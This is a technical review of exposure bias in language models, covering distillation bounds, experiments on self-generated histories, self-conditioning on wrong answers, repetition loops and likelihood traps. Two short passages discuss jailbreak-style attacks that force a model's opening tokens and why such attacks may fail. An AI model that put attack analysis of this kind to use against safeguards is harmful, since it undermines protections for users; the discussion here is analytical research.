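The bounds so far give an error in an adjective the same weight as an error in a calculation. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, derived a bound that treats them differently. They study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They define exposure bias as the average distance between the two models' next-token probabilities on histories the small model wrote, minus the same average on histories the large model wrote. If the distance is the KL divergence, this corresponds to the part of the regret above Te. It is negative if the small model matches the large one more closely on its own text than on the large model's.

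The bound depends on a quantity κ (kappa), which measures how much damage one particular token does after one particular history. Let the large model write as usual, except that it must write token a whenever it reaches history s. Work out how much the small model's average error rises over the resulting histories, and divide the rise by how often the large model normally reaches s. The result is κ(a | s), and the bound is

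exposure bias ≤ average over s of [ Σ κ(a | s) × d(a | s) + C × (Σ d(a | s))² ]

Both sums are over all tokens a, and d(a | s) is the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities for a. The average is over histories that the large model writes, and C is a positive constant. Wang and colleagues call a history a "bridge" if its κ values sum to more than a chosen threshold, and a "garden" otherwise. For example, a plus sign in a derivation is a bridge, because a minus sign in its place can break all the reasoning that follows. The choice between "excellent" and "great" in a conversation is a garden.

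Suppose the large model almost always writes the plus sign, while the small model gives the minus sign a probability of 2%. If κ for the minus sign is 50, this adds 0.02 × 50, or 1, to the first sum. In the garden example, suppose the large model almost always writes "excellent" and the small one writes "great" 20% of the time. If κ for "great" is 0.1, this adds only 0.02. The garden error is ten times as frequent but adds a fiftieth as much, a difference that the average loss per token doesn't capture.

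However, the second term counteracts this weighting, because it contains no κ and, in this example, is 100 times larger in the garden than at the bridge. The weighting therefore dominates only when the two models differ little or C is small. The definition of κ also allows negative values, since a forced token may lead to text that is easier for the small model to predict. The first sum is then guaranteed to be an upper bound only if it uses the absolute value of κ.

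Wang and colleagues describe the theorem's conditions as mild. The loss must have a maximum, probabilities must not vanish, and the small model must not reach any history vastly more often than the large model does. The last condition excludes the situation that worried researchers in 2015, where a model ends up in contexts that real text almost never contains. Calculating κ exactly is infeasible for large models because it requires a separate comparison for every history and token. Wang and colleagues calculated it exactly in small artificial tasks, where the largest values fell at points that decided the meaning. For real models, they used substitutes such as the large model's confidence in its top choice.

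The first token of a response to a harmful request often settles whether the model refuses, but it may not be a bridge by the definition of κ. If the large model normally complies but is forced to begin with "I'm sorry", it would probably go on to decline, and so would the small model. The two would still agree closely, so κ would be small even though the attack had failed. The theorem of Ross and Bagnell handles this case better, because its cost can be anything between 0 and 1, including a judge's verdict that the model refused. With that cost, one wrong token at the start can produce the worst case, in which the model refuses throughout the response.

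## Experiments that change the history a model continues from

The theory allows anything from no accumulation of errors to one wrong token spoiling everything after it. Experiments can narrow this range because an experimenter can supply part of the model's response. Suppose a model receives the same prompt twice, followed once by 60 tokens of real text and once by 60 tokens it generated earlier. The model and the length of the history are the same both times, so if the continuations differ in quality, the likely cause is where the history came from.

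If continuing from its own text makes a model write worse, it should write better when it continues from real text. If errors also accumulate, this advantage should grow as the history gets longer. An advantage measured at a single length supports only the first claim.

### Real text against the model's own text

He et al. published this experiment in 2019 and revised it in 2021. Their main model was a 16-layer Transformer-XL, an early transformer designed for long texts, and they repeated many of the tests on a three-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They trained both models with teacher forcing on Wikitext-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia. On unseen articles, the Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 27.8 and the LSTM reached 34.8.

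He and colleagues began with an informal comparison of four kinds of history, each 120 tokens long: real article text, 20 real tokens followed by the model's own text, real text with its words shuffled, and random words. For an article on the air force officer Frank Headlam, the model continued the real history with a sentence about his promotion to squadron leader. After its own text, it wrote that he flew Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers". The researchers saw no noticeable difference in quality between continuations of real text and of the model's own text, so they were evidently judging fluency more than truth. The model also wrote fairly good sentences after shuffled text, and some basic grammar survived even after random words.

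They then defined two ratios. The first, EB-M, compares the quality of whole continuations:

EB-M = score after real histories / score after the model's own histories

A value above 1 means that the model does worse when continuing its own text. Each continuation was 20 tokens long and was scored with standard automatic measures. Some, such as BLEU, measure how many of the model's short word sequences also occur in a pool of real passages. Others measure diversity, such as backward BLEU, which measures how much of the real text's phrasing also appears in the model's output. None of them measure whether a continuation fits its own history, so they don't penalize a fluent change of subject. Another weakness is that even when the history is real, only the first token of the continuation follows purely real text. The twentieth also follows 19 tokens that the model generated.

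The second ratio, EB-C, avoids both problems by looking at a single next token:

EB-C = distance from the correct probabilities on the model's own histories / the same distance on real histories

Nobody knows the correct next-token probabilities for Wikipedia, so He and colleagues used a trained 16-layer model in place of the source of real text. They generated a training set from it, about as large as the original, and trained a new four-layer model on that set. The correct probabilities were then those of the larger model. The smaller model imitated it rather poorly, with a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text against 24 for the larger model, so there was ample opportunity for exposure bias to appear.

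The table shows some of the transformer results. The last two rows are for shuffled real text instead of the model's own text.

| Ratio | 20-token history | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon distance | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| EB-M, BLEU, shuffled text | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon distance, shuffled text | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

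Real histories improved the results by at most about 1 to 2%. Backward BLEU rose gradually with length, but by not much more than the variation between repeated runs, and no other measure rose clearly. He and colleagues found similar results with histories of 80 and 100 tokens, with continuations of ten tokens, and with top-k sampling in place of plain sampling.

The rows for shuffled text check whether the measures can detect damage at all, since a measure that detects nothing could also give a ratio near 1. The measures do detect damage, at least when it is crude. When He and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens in a real history with random ones, the BLEU score of the continuation fell by about 10%. The model's own text evidently disturbs the continuation much less.

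He and colleagues also tested the premise that a model does not soon get back to good text. After a shuffled history, they let the model write freely for a while before they began scoring. The longer this gap, the closer both ratios came to 1. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it may keep errors from building up. Under EB-M, a model counts as recovered even if it drops the garbled subject and starts a new one. That standard is reasonable for fluency but would be poor for a calculation, where dropping the subject means losing the answer.

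Human raters largely agreed with the automatic measures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 250 continuations for each type and length of history on a scale from 0 to 5, with five people rating each one. They judged quality before they saw the history, so that its flaws would not affect their rating. With 60-token histories, continuations scored 3.61 for quality after real text and 3.59 after the model's own. For consistency with the history, they scored 3.93 after real text and 3.80 after the model's own, a larger gap of about 3%. He et al. had expected this, since it is harder to be consistent with a muddled history. Neither gap clearly grew as the history lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens.

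He and colleagues also give a reason to expect a small effect. Suppose half of all real texts begin with A and half with B, and a model's predictions for the second token are off by 0.4 after A and correct after B. Its average error on real histories is 0.2. If the model begins 90% of its own texts with A, its average error on its own histories is 0.36, so EB-C, the ratio of the two, is 1.8. The ratio is large only if the model generates the histories it handles badly much more often than they occur in real texts. Teacher forcing tends to produce the reverse, because the model trains more on histories that are common in the training data and also assigns them higher probability. The argument is weaker for histories that never occur in the training data, which were the original worry in 2015.

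A model can have a ratio near 1 and still write badly. A model that ignores its history and picks words by their overall frequency would have no exposure bias by either measure, but its text would be gibberish. In the same study, ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing, mostly had EB-C values below 1, so it did better on its own text than on real text. Yet its developers acknowledged that it produced worse text than an ordinary model.

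### A second model as the expert

In 2022 *Why Exposure Bias Matters* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. To measure the regret in practice, it used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikitext-103 as the expert. The model under test was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, in its original form. It continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a maximum length of 512 tokens.

The main measure is excess error, the percentage by which the regret exceeds Te, the baseline for a model whose own text does no harm:

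excess error = (regret − Te) / Te

The excess grew almost in a straight line with length, and the paper describes the growth of the total as near-quadratic. The size of the excess depended on the decoding method:

| Decoding method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search with a beam of five | 70% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens, up to 94% of the total probability | 49% |
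| Plain sampling | 39% |
| Top-k sampling with k = 100 | 35% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 | 25% |

The caption of one figure puts greedy decoding at over 70%, so the second row is less certain than it looks.

"Near-quadratic" describes the shape of the curve better than its size. If the excess rises in a straight line to 61% at the full length, it is about 30% at half the length. Going from half to full length then multiplies the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth.

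Because e comes from real histories, it is the same for every decoding method, so any difference between greedy decoding and sampling must come from the histories they produce. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* also links lower excess error to better text, since greedy decoding and beam search had higher excess error and gave by far the most repetitive output. This association is loose because it rests on six methods and one model. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 had the lowest excess error, and it produced a sample about General Grant's arrest at "the Battle of Camp Amish". The paper rates such samples as the most coherent of the set, which suggests that the others were poor.

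The paper also argues that perplexity misses accumulated error. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token on real histories, but only 0.40 with the regret divided by length. The first correlation is close to 1 almost by definition, because the two quantities differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. The second is a real finding, but it comes from comparing different text lengths for a single model. It shows that perplexity doesn't track how regret changes along a text, but not that a model with lower perplexity would have as much regret as one with higher perplexity.

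### Why the two studies disagree

Decoding explains at most part of the gap between the two studies. He and colleagues sampled their text, while the highest excess errors in the later study come from greedy decoding and beam search. But even plain sampling has an excess error of 39% there, compared with 1 to 2% in the earlier study.

Differences in text length explain much of the remaining disagreement. If the excess under sampling grows linearly to 39% over roughly 500 tokens, it is about 5% over the first 60. EB-C measures the gap at one position rather than the running total, so the comparable figure is the gap at the 60th token, which would be about 9% on the same assumption. The two results, 9% and 1%, then still disagree, but by much less.

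The measures also respond differently when a model becomes overconfident. Suppose the expert gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, while the model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. If the model's probabilities shift to 0.999 and 0.001, the total variation distance, which He and colleagues also used, rises by 2%, from 0.490 to 0.499. The measure in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* rises by 71%, from 1.61 to 2.76, because it contains a logarithm with no upper limit. A model that is repeating itself tends to give its next word a probability close to 1, so a modest number of repetitive passages could account for much of the excess.

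The expert's probabilities are also a doubtful standard on odd histories. The expert is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on edited encyclopedia articles, and nothing in those articles resembles some of the text it has to continue, such as the same sentence about a blockade four times in a row. If the two models disagree more and more as a text goes on, either model may be the one going wrong. In the EB-C experiment, the larger model had generated the training data, so its probabilities were correct by construction even on odd histories.

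Finally, the definition of exposure bias requires the "real" histories to be a sample of the model's own training data, but these came from Wikitext-103, on which GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned. If GPT-2 continues an encyclopedia article in the style of a blog post, the expert may keep giving encyclopedia style more probability than GPT-2 does. The measured difference between the two models then grows, although neither has made a mistake.

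The result of He and colleagues is the better supported of the two for fluency over about 100 tokens of sampled text, because three quite different kinds of measurement agree. Only the later study covers several hundred tokens, and it can't separate damage from disagreement. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models were tiny by current standards and weren't trained as chat models.

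Even taken at face value, neither study suggests that errors build up much within a short target opening. On the straight-line assumption, greedy decoding's excess error over the first ten tokens would be about 1%. Wikipedia prompts are very different from adversarial inputs, so this is only an indication, but it suggests that a gradual build-up of errors is an unlikely cause when an attack fails within its opening.

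### Wrong answers in the history

Most of what a model writes is fine, so comparing real with generated text mixes good and bad histories. A more direct experiment controls how many mistakes the history contains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using far more capable models and a task with right answers.

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a list of five-letter words. On every turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, only repeating one easy step. Sinha and colleagues score each turn by whether the model updated its previous reported total correctly, even if that total was wrong. If the true total is 45 but the model reported 40, and the next number is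 7, then 47 counts as correct. Because earlier errors are not counted again, any fall in accuracy per turn means that the model has become worse at the step itself.

Nearly all the models in two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would complete all 15 turns 86% of the time. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, so the simplest argument about error growth, which assumes independent errors, does not describe these models.

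This decline could come from the length of the context or from the model's own mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing model size largely removed the effect of length but did not reduce self-conditioning. The largest models without a reasoning stage, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also did worse as the share of wrong answers rose.

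This is the clearest evidence so far that errors in the history cause more errors. It fits less well with the usual explanation, that the context is unlike anything in the training data. If unfamiliarity were the cause, a better model should be less affected, as Schmidt's argument about the mismatch implies. Sinha and colleagues suggest instead that the models are continuing the text in the most likely way, as they were trained to do. In real documents, a long column of wrong sums is good evidence that the next sum will be wrong too. A model that matched its training data perfectly would use this pattern, so self-conditioning could persist without any mismatch. The same ability lets a model learn a task from correct examples in its prompt.

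Models that reason before they respond behaved differently. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that training with rewards for correct answers may have weakened the tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The second is that the software removes earlier reasoning from the history, so the model works on each turn more or less afresh. The reasoning they inspected also did not refer back to earlier answers. Some of their other tests favour the second reason. Deleting earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without a thinking mode, while asking those models to reason step by step or check their answers did not remove it.

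How much of this carries over to ordinary generation depends on the text. The injected errors were all of one kind, appeared in the same position in every turn, and continued until the moment of measurement, so the models had a strong pattern to follow and no stretch of correct work in which to recover. When He and colleagues gave their model such a stretch, it recovered. A typical response contains a few scattered mistakes of different kinds, which is closer to the low end of the range that Sinha and colleagues tested than to a history in which everything is wrong. Long tasks made of many similar steps resemble the experiments more closely. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in benchmarks for AI agents, including simulated housework and online shopping.

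Their experiment also works one turn at a time, while exposure bias concerns single tokens. They describe the two as similar issues at different levels, which seems right. But a wrong answer at the end of a turn is much easier to notice than an odd adjective in the middle of a sentence.

### Students on their own histories

Most measurements of exposure bias from 2026 come from distillation. Distillation suits the theory because the large teacher model can serve as the expert for the small student and supply a probability for every token. But the teacher has the same problem as GPT-2's expert, because it has to evaluate histories that it would not have generated.

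Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined this difficulty directly in *Backtracking When It Strays* (they are a different group from the one that divided histories into bridges and gardens). They used two large reasoning models as teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned from the teacher's written solutions. They compared each model's next-token probabilities after a solution written by the teacher with its probabilities after one written by the student. For both the student and the teacher, the KL divergence between these two sets of probabilities grew with the length of the solution. Wang and colleagues call the student's drift exposure bias and the teacher's "reversed exposure bias", and interpret both as a build-up of errors.

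However, the divergence can grow without any errors. Two people who solve the same problem correctly will soon be writing different things. At token 500, one may be simplifying a fraction while the other is checking the answer, and a model that follows both solutions should make different predictions for them. A useful control would compare two solutions written by the teacher. If the divergence grew just as fast between those, it would reflect ordinary variety.

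A second finding in the same study has a similar problem. On solutions written by the student, the student gave its own tokens higher probabilities than the teacher did. Any two models that differ will show this on average, whatever their quality, because a model tends to sample tokens to which it gives high probability. The teacher's drift is still a good reason for caution. If a teacher's predictions change when it is given a student's text, researchers who use the teacher as the expert can't assume that every disagreement is a mistake by the student.

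In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the excess-error measure to small models that answer questions about images, again with the teacher as the expert. In students trained by ordinary methods, the excess rose quickly at the start of a response and then levelled off at around 30%. The levelling off is more interesting than the figure because a constant excess means that total error grows linearly with length. At 30%, it is 1.3 times Te at every length. The gap between the two totals keeps widening, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but only because both totals keep rising. On this evidence, the student's own histories make it somewhat worse early in a response but no worse after that.

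This differs from the straight-line rise in GPT-2, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to identify one cause. The image remains available throughout the response and may keep errors from building up, much as the source sentence does in translation. The students had also learned from the same kind of data they were tested on. When Chen and colleagues trained a student to match the teacher after single tokens it had sampled itself, the excess stayed between −10% and 10%. The negative values early in the response mean that the student was closer to the teacher on its own text than on the reference text.

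*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model to match a teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions, always on fixed texts rather than text the student has generated. The teacher is a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest student has 120 million. Dhakal and colleagues report that excess error fell well below that of standard distillation. Excess error can therefore fall without exposing a model to its own histories, and a closer overall match to the teacher may be enough.

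Excess error is a ratio, so comparing it across students can mislead. Suppose one student has an average error of 0.10 per token on the teacher's histories and 0.13 on its own, an excess of 30%. A second student has errors of 0.05 and 0.075, an excess of 50%. The second student has more exposure bias by this measure, but it imitates the teacher better on both kinds of history and is therefore the better choice for actual use.

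### Models that do not write from left to right

The problem also affects diffusion language models, which don't write one token after another but start with a response made up entirely of blanks and fill it in over many steps. At each step the model predicts all the missing tokens, keeps its most confident predictions, and uses them as context for the next step. These tokens take the place of a history, and they may lie anywhere in the response.

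During standard training, the model sees a real text with randomly chosen tokens blanked out and predicts them all in one step, so every visible token is correct. In use, the visible tokens of the response are the model's own earlier guesses. In *MemDLM*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch exposure bias too, and several other groups have proposed ways to reduce it. A second mismatch would remain even if every guess were right. Training blanks out tokens at random, but a model in use fills in the easy ones first, so it tends to have several hard ones left to predict together late in the process. Greedy decoding makes histories atypical in a similar way.

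Pei and colleagues changed the training so that the model runs through a short stretch of the filling-in process before each update and stores what it learns in temporary weights. On a test that requires following variables through a text of about 8,000 tokens, one model's score rose from 78.8% to 94.8%, even with the temporary weights switched off in use. Pei and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between training and use and to a lighter load on the model's attention to long texts. The test result doesn't show how much each contributed. The test mainly measures whether a model can find information in a long prompt, and the prompt is real text in both training and use.

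## Studies of likelihood and text quality

A low loss on a text means that the model assigns it a high probability. Since 2019, several studies have found that decoding methods that search for the most probable continuation often produce bad text. Exposure bias is one possible reason, but this could also happen with a model that has no trouble continuing its own text.

### Repetition under greedy decoding and beam search

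In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 model to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the first few words of a web page that was not in the training data. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. They also computed the probability GPT-2 assigned to each text.

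| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with a beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling (k = 40) at a temperature of 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens, up to 95% of the total probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text to which GPT-2 assigned far higher probability than human writing, but much of it was repetitive. One beam-search passage kept repeating the same clause about computer vision. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated, even if the phrase consisted of random words. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes the same self-reinforcement for whole sentences.

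Wider beams in beam search find more probable text, but they produced fewer repetitive loops. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this largely to length, because wider beams also produced shorter texts. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) also found less repetition with larger beams in German-to-English translation.

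The last row of the table is the most relevant to exposure bias. If GPT-2 had matched human writing perfectly, its samples would have had the same perplexity as human text, but their perplexity was nearly twice as high. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that sampling unlikely tokens creates a difficult context for predicting the next ones, which is essentially exposure bias. However, GPT-2 may simply give too much probability to unlikely tokens in every context. Measuring how spread out its predictions are after human text would distinguish these explanations. If they were as spread out there as after its own text, the sampled context would not be the cause.

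### Empty translations

Beam search can miss the most probable text, so the search might be the cause of bad output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ruled out this explanation by finding the most probable translation exactly. Adding a token cannot raise a text's probability, so their search can drop a partial translation and all its continuations once it is less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

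A transformer translated 2,169 English sentences into German using exact search, which finds the translation the model rates most probable. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, against 30.3 for beam search with ten candidates. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these failures kept its output usable.

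An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because a translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 as the first token, the empty translation is more probable than a good translation of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, which has a total probability of about 0.0008. Longer translations tend to have even lower probabilities, and the empty translation was the most probable one for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

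Exposure bias can't explain why the end marker has this probability. The model predicts it from the source sentence alone, as it does the first token of every training example. The model also gives the empty translation a higher probability than the human reference, whose probability is calculated using only the reference's own tokens as history.

Either the training data contain a few blank translations, which a perfect model would reproduce, or the model overestimates the probability of stopping immediately. A larger transformer assigned the highest probability to the empty translation for only 25.8% of the sentences, which suggests that model error causes at least part of the effect.

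Stahlberg and Byrne also restricted the search to translations as long as the human reference. On the 48.3% of sentences where this slower search finished, the most probable translation scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search at 37.0. A translation system wouldn't normally know the reference length, but the result suggests that probability is a decent guide to quality when the source sentence fixes the content and the length is right.

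### Human ratings across the range of probabilities

Both studies looked mainly at the most probable text or text close to it. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) covered the whole range of probabilities. They chose 100 GPT-2 continuations with very different probabilities and had 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

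Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of −58.09 and fell at higher values. For a continuation of 30 tokens, this is an average loss of 1.94 per token. Zhang and colleagues call the decline the likelihood trap. After a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation with an ordinary sentence about the team's players had a log-probability of −74, while one that went back to copying the prompt had −14. The turning point is approximate because each point on the curve averages only five continuations.

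Zhang and colleagues estimated that less than 0.5% of samples fall into the trap beyond the turning point, though for some prompts the share was nearly half. They built a decoding method that favours probable texts but discards any beyond the turning point. Raters preferred the output of every other method in the study. In a separate comparison of texts with the same total probability, raters preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to those from plain sampling. Two texts with equal loss can therefore differ in quality even outside the trap. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the causes.

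### A perfect model of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model assigns heads exactly that probability. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10²³, which is about 11 million times that of any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. So 100 tosses give exactly 60 heads about 8% of the time and almost always give a number close to 60, but in practice they never give 100.

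When a model correctly predicts independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, greedy decoding of 100 tosses writes "heads" 100 times. The average loss of that text is 0.51 nats per toss, against 0.67 for a typical sequence, so the output is more probable than real data but completely repetitive. The model has no exposure bias, since its probabilities are correct and don't depend on earlier tosses, but looking for the most probable text still fails.

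*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends a theorem from information theory to language models. The average loss of a long sampled text is close to the model's average uncertainty, so samples come almost entirely from a "typical set" of texts with about that loss. The most probable text can lie far outside this set. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the idea to decoding but warns that drawing texts directly from a model's typical set would not work well, because real models differ from human language.

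The coin example shows why the most probable text is unusual, but not why readers dislike it. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so text made only of predictable words is uninformative. If they are right, even a perfect model of human writing would produce dull text under greedy decoding.

It is less clear whether a perfect model would also loop. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 repeats the sentence before it, and no other specific sentence has a probability above one in a million. The most probable next sentence is then a repeat, although something else follows 999 times in 1,000. But greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so the first token of the repeat must be more probable than any other token that could start the sentence. The fact that the most probable text can be atypical is therefore a weaker explanation for greedy loops than for the bad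 results of exact search.

### Chiang and Chen's case for exposure bias

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, argue that the model's own mistakes help cause repetitive loops. They say that if exposure bias is responsible, the text before a loop must already contain mistakes, and those mistakes must put the model into an internal state that did not occur in training.

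To check for mistakes, researchers gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of web texts and had it continue them with greedy decoding. They compared 50 of these continuations with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and looked only at the text before GPT-2 began repeating itself. They correctly identified the generated text 78% of the time, against 50% by chance. A second model, trained to fill in blanked-out words, also scored the generated text as less natural than real text, especially just after the prompt.

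For the second condition, the study recorded GPT-2's internal states and counted how many states from real text lay within a fixed distance of each. Under greedy decoding, the count fell quickly as the text got longer, and about 93% of the passages ended in loops. Under sampling, the count fell only slightly, and fewer than 1% looped.

Both conditions are necessary, as Chiang and Chen say, but meeting them doesn't rule out the rival explanation. Greedy output from the perfect coin model would also meet them. That output is always all heads, while only 0.6% of real ten-toss sequences are, so a judge would easily spot the generated sequences, and a network that read them would probably enter unusual states.

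Chiang and Chen's measurements just before the loops fit the exposure bias argument poorly. When they compared GPT-2's states with states from its training texts, the count of neighbours dipped and then rose sharply as the loop approached, so the model was moving closer to what it had seen in training. The count kept falling only in the comparison with unseen texts. Chiang and Chen suggest that the model was mistaking unreal text for familiar text, which may be true but is a different fault from failing in an unfamiliar state.

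Chiang and Chen also studied how loops continue. They gave GPT-2 an article excerpt followed by a human-written sentence, then measured how similar its next words were to that sentence on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.15 when the sentence appeared once and 0.49 when it appeared three times. Since a human wrote the sentence, the copying didn't depend on an earlier mistake by the model. Sentences from GPT-2's own loops scored higher, at 0.45 after one appearance and 0.89 after three, but Chiang and Chen had selected them because the model had already repeated them.

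The sampling results also fit poorly with Chiang and Chen's account. A model that samples is still continuing its own text, and plain sampling adds more strange tokens to that text than greedy decoding does, yet it hardly ever loops. Chiang and Chen conclude only that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. A stronger test would be to replace the generated text before a loop with real text and check whether greedy decoding still loops. They noticed that loops tended to start later after longer real prompts, but one would expect that delay if greedy decoding has to generate some text before it loops, whatever the starting point.

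### Loops in reasoning models

After GPT-2, looping became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%.

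Some of these models had learned from solutions written by a larger model, which makes it possible to test the coin explanation. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. But OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Most of the student's loops therefore come from errors in what it learned, and greedy decoding of a correct distribution can explain only a few.

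Such errors need not involve exposure bias. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on walks through a graph in which five paths lead away from a central starting point and only one reaches the goal. At each step, the walks in the training data move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. The model can't learn which path is right, so it divides the 0.7 among all five, about 0.14 each. Returning to the start is then the most probable step, and greedy decoding keeps choosing it. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing a path. The first wrong step follows an ordinary history, so the model would make the same error under teacher forcing.

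In another version, all five paths were equally good to try, but the model kept returning to one or two of them. Pipis and colleagues infer that part of this preference was there from the start, rather than coming from the model copying its own earlier choices, because its second choice, which greedy decoding does not take, also stayed the same between 60% of consecutive visits.

Earlier output matters once a loop is under way. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in 1,000 with a walk that only looped, the trained model assigned looping a higher and higher probability as a loop went on. A perfect model would do the same, because an ordinary walk goes from the start to the centre and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a walk is one of the pure loops is therefore about 10% after three rounds and 71% after five. As with the wrong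 sums in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, the model's past output affects the next step because the training data contain that pattern.

Pipis and colleagues accept that errors may also build up in real models, where they can't separate the causes as clearly. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B derived the same fact several times in different words before it began repeating one sentence endlessly. When QwQ-32B took over just before that final loop, also with greedy decoding, it made progress, so the earlier text had not made progress impossible. Having the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, continue from text written by its teacher, QwQ-32B, would show whether the student's own earlier text had contributed to the loop.

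*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found loops in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed ones, and reports that circular reasoning consistently comes before repeated wording. Studies that look only for repeated words will therefore place the start of the problem too late. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) attributes repetition to exposure bias in a 27-billion-parameter model converted to write single bytes instead of tokens. Repeated sequences of eight units appeared in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% and 13% for two other models, though a stricter count of loops and repeated sentences gave only 4 to 6%. The paper estimates that working in bytes amplifies exposure bias about fourfold, but also notes that the original model already tended to repeat itself while reasoning.

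### When a lower loss gives better answers

Developers often generate many responses and keep the best one, a method called best-of-N. It doesn't matter much there if most responses are poor, as long as a good one turns up. The measure that *The Coverage Principle* proposes in place of the average loss reflects this:

Cov(N) = share of reference responses y for which p(y | prompt) / q(y | prompt) ≥ N

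Here, p is the probability of a response in the training data's distribution, and q is its probability under the model. The measure counts responses for which p/q is at least N, meaning the model makes them at least N times too rare, so a lower value is better. The excess loss is the average of log(p/q), which a few extreme values can dominate.

Suppose every prompt has exactly one right answer. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 on every prompt. Another is almost certain of the right answer on 95% of the prompts, but gives it a probability of two in a billion on the other 5%.

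| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Cov(10) | 0% | 5% |
| Success with 1 attempt | 20% | 95% |
| Success with 10 attempts | 89% | 95% |
| Success with 50 attempts | over 99.99% | 95% |

The uneven model has the lower loss and does much better with a single attempt, but it does worse with 14 or more. *The Coverage Principle* reports a similar reversal in transformers trained to find paths through graphs. Loss kept improving during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Loss and coverage predicted success about equally well when the models had few attempts, but coverage was the better predictor when they had many, and models with lower loss could then even succeed less often.

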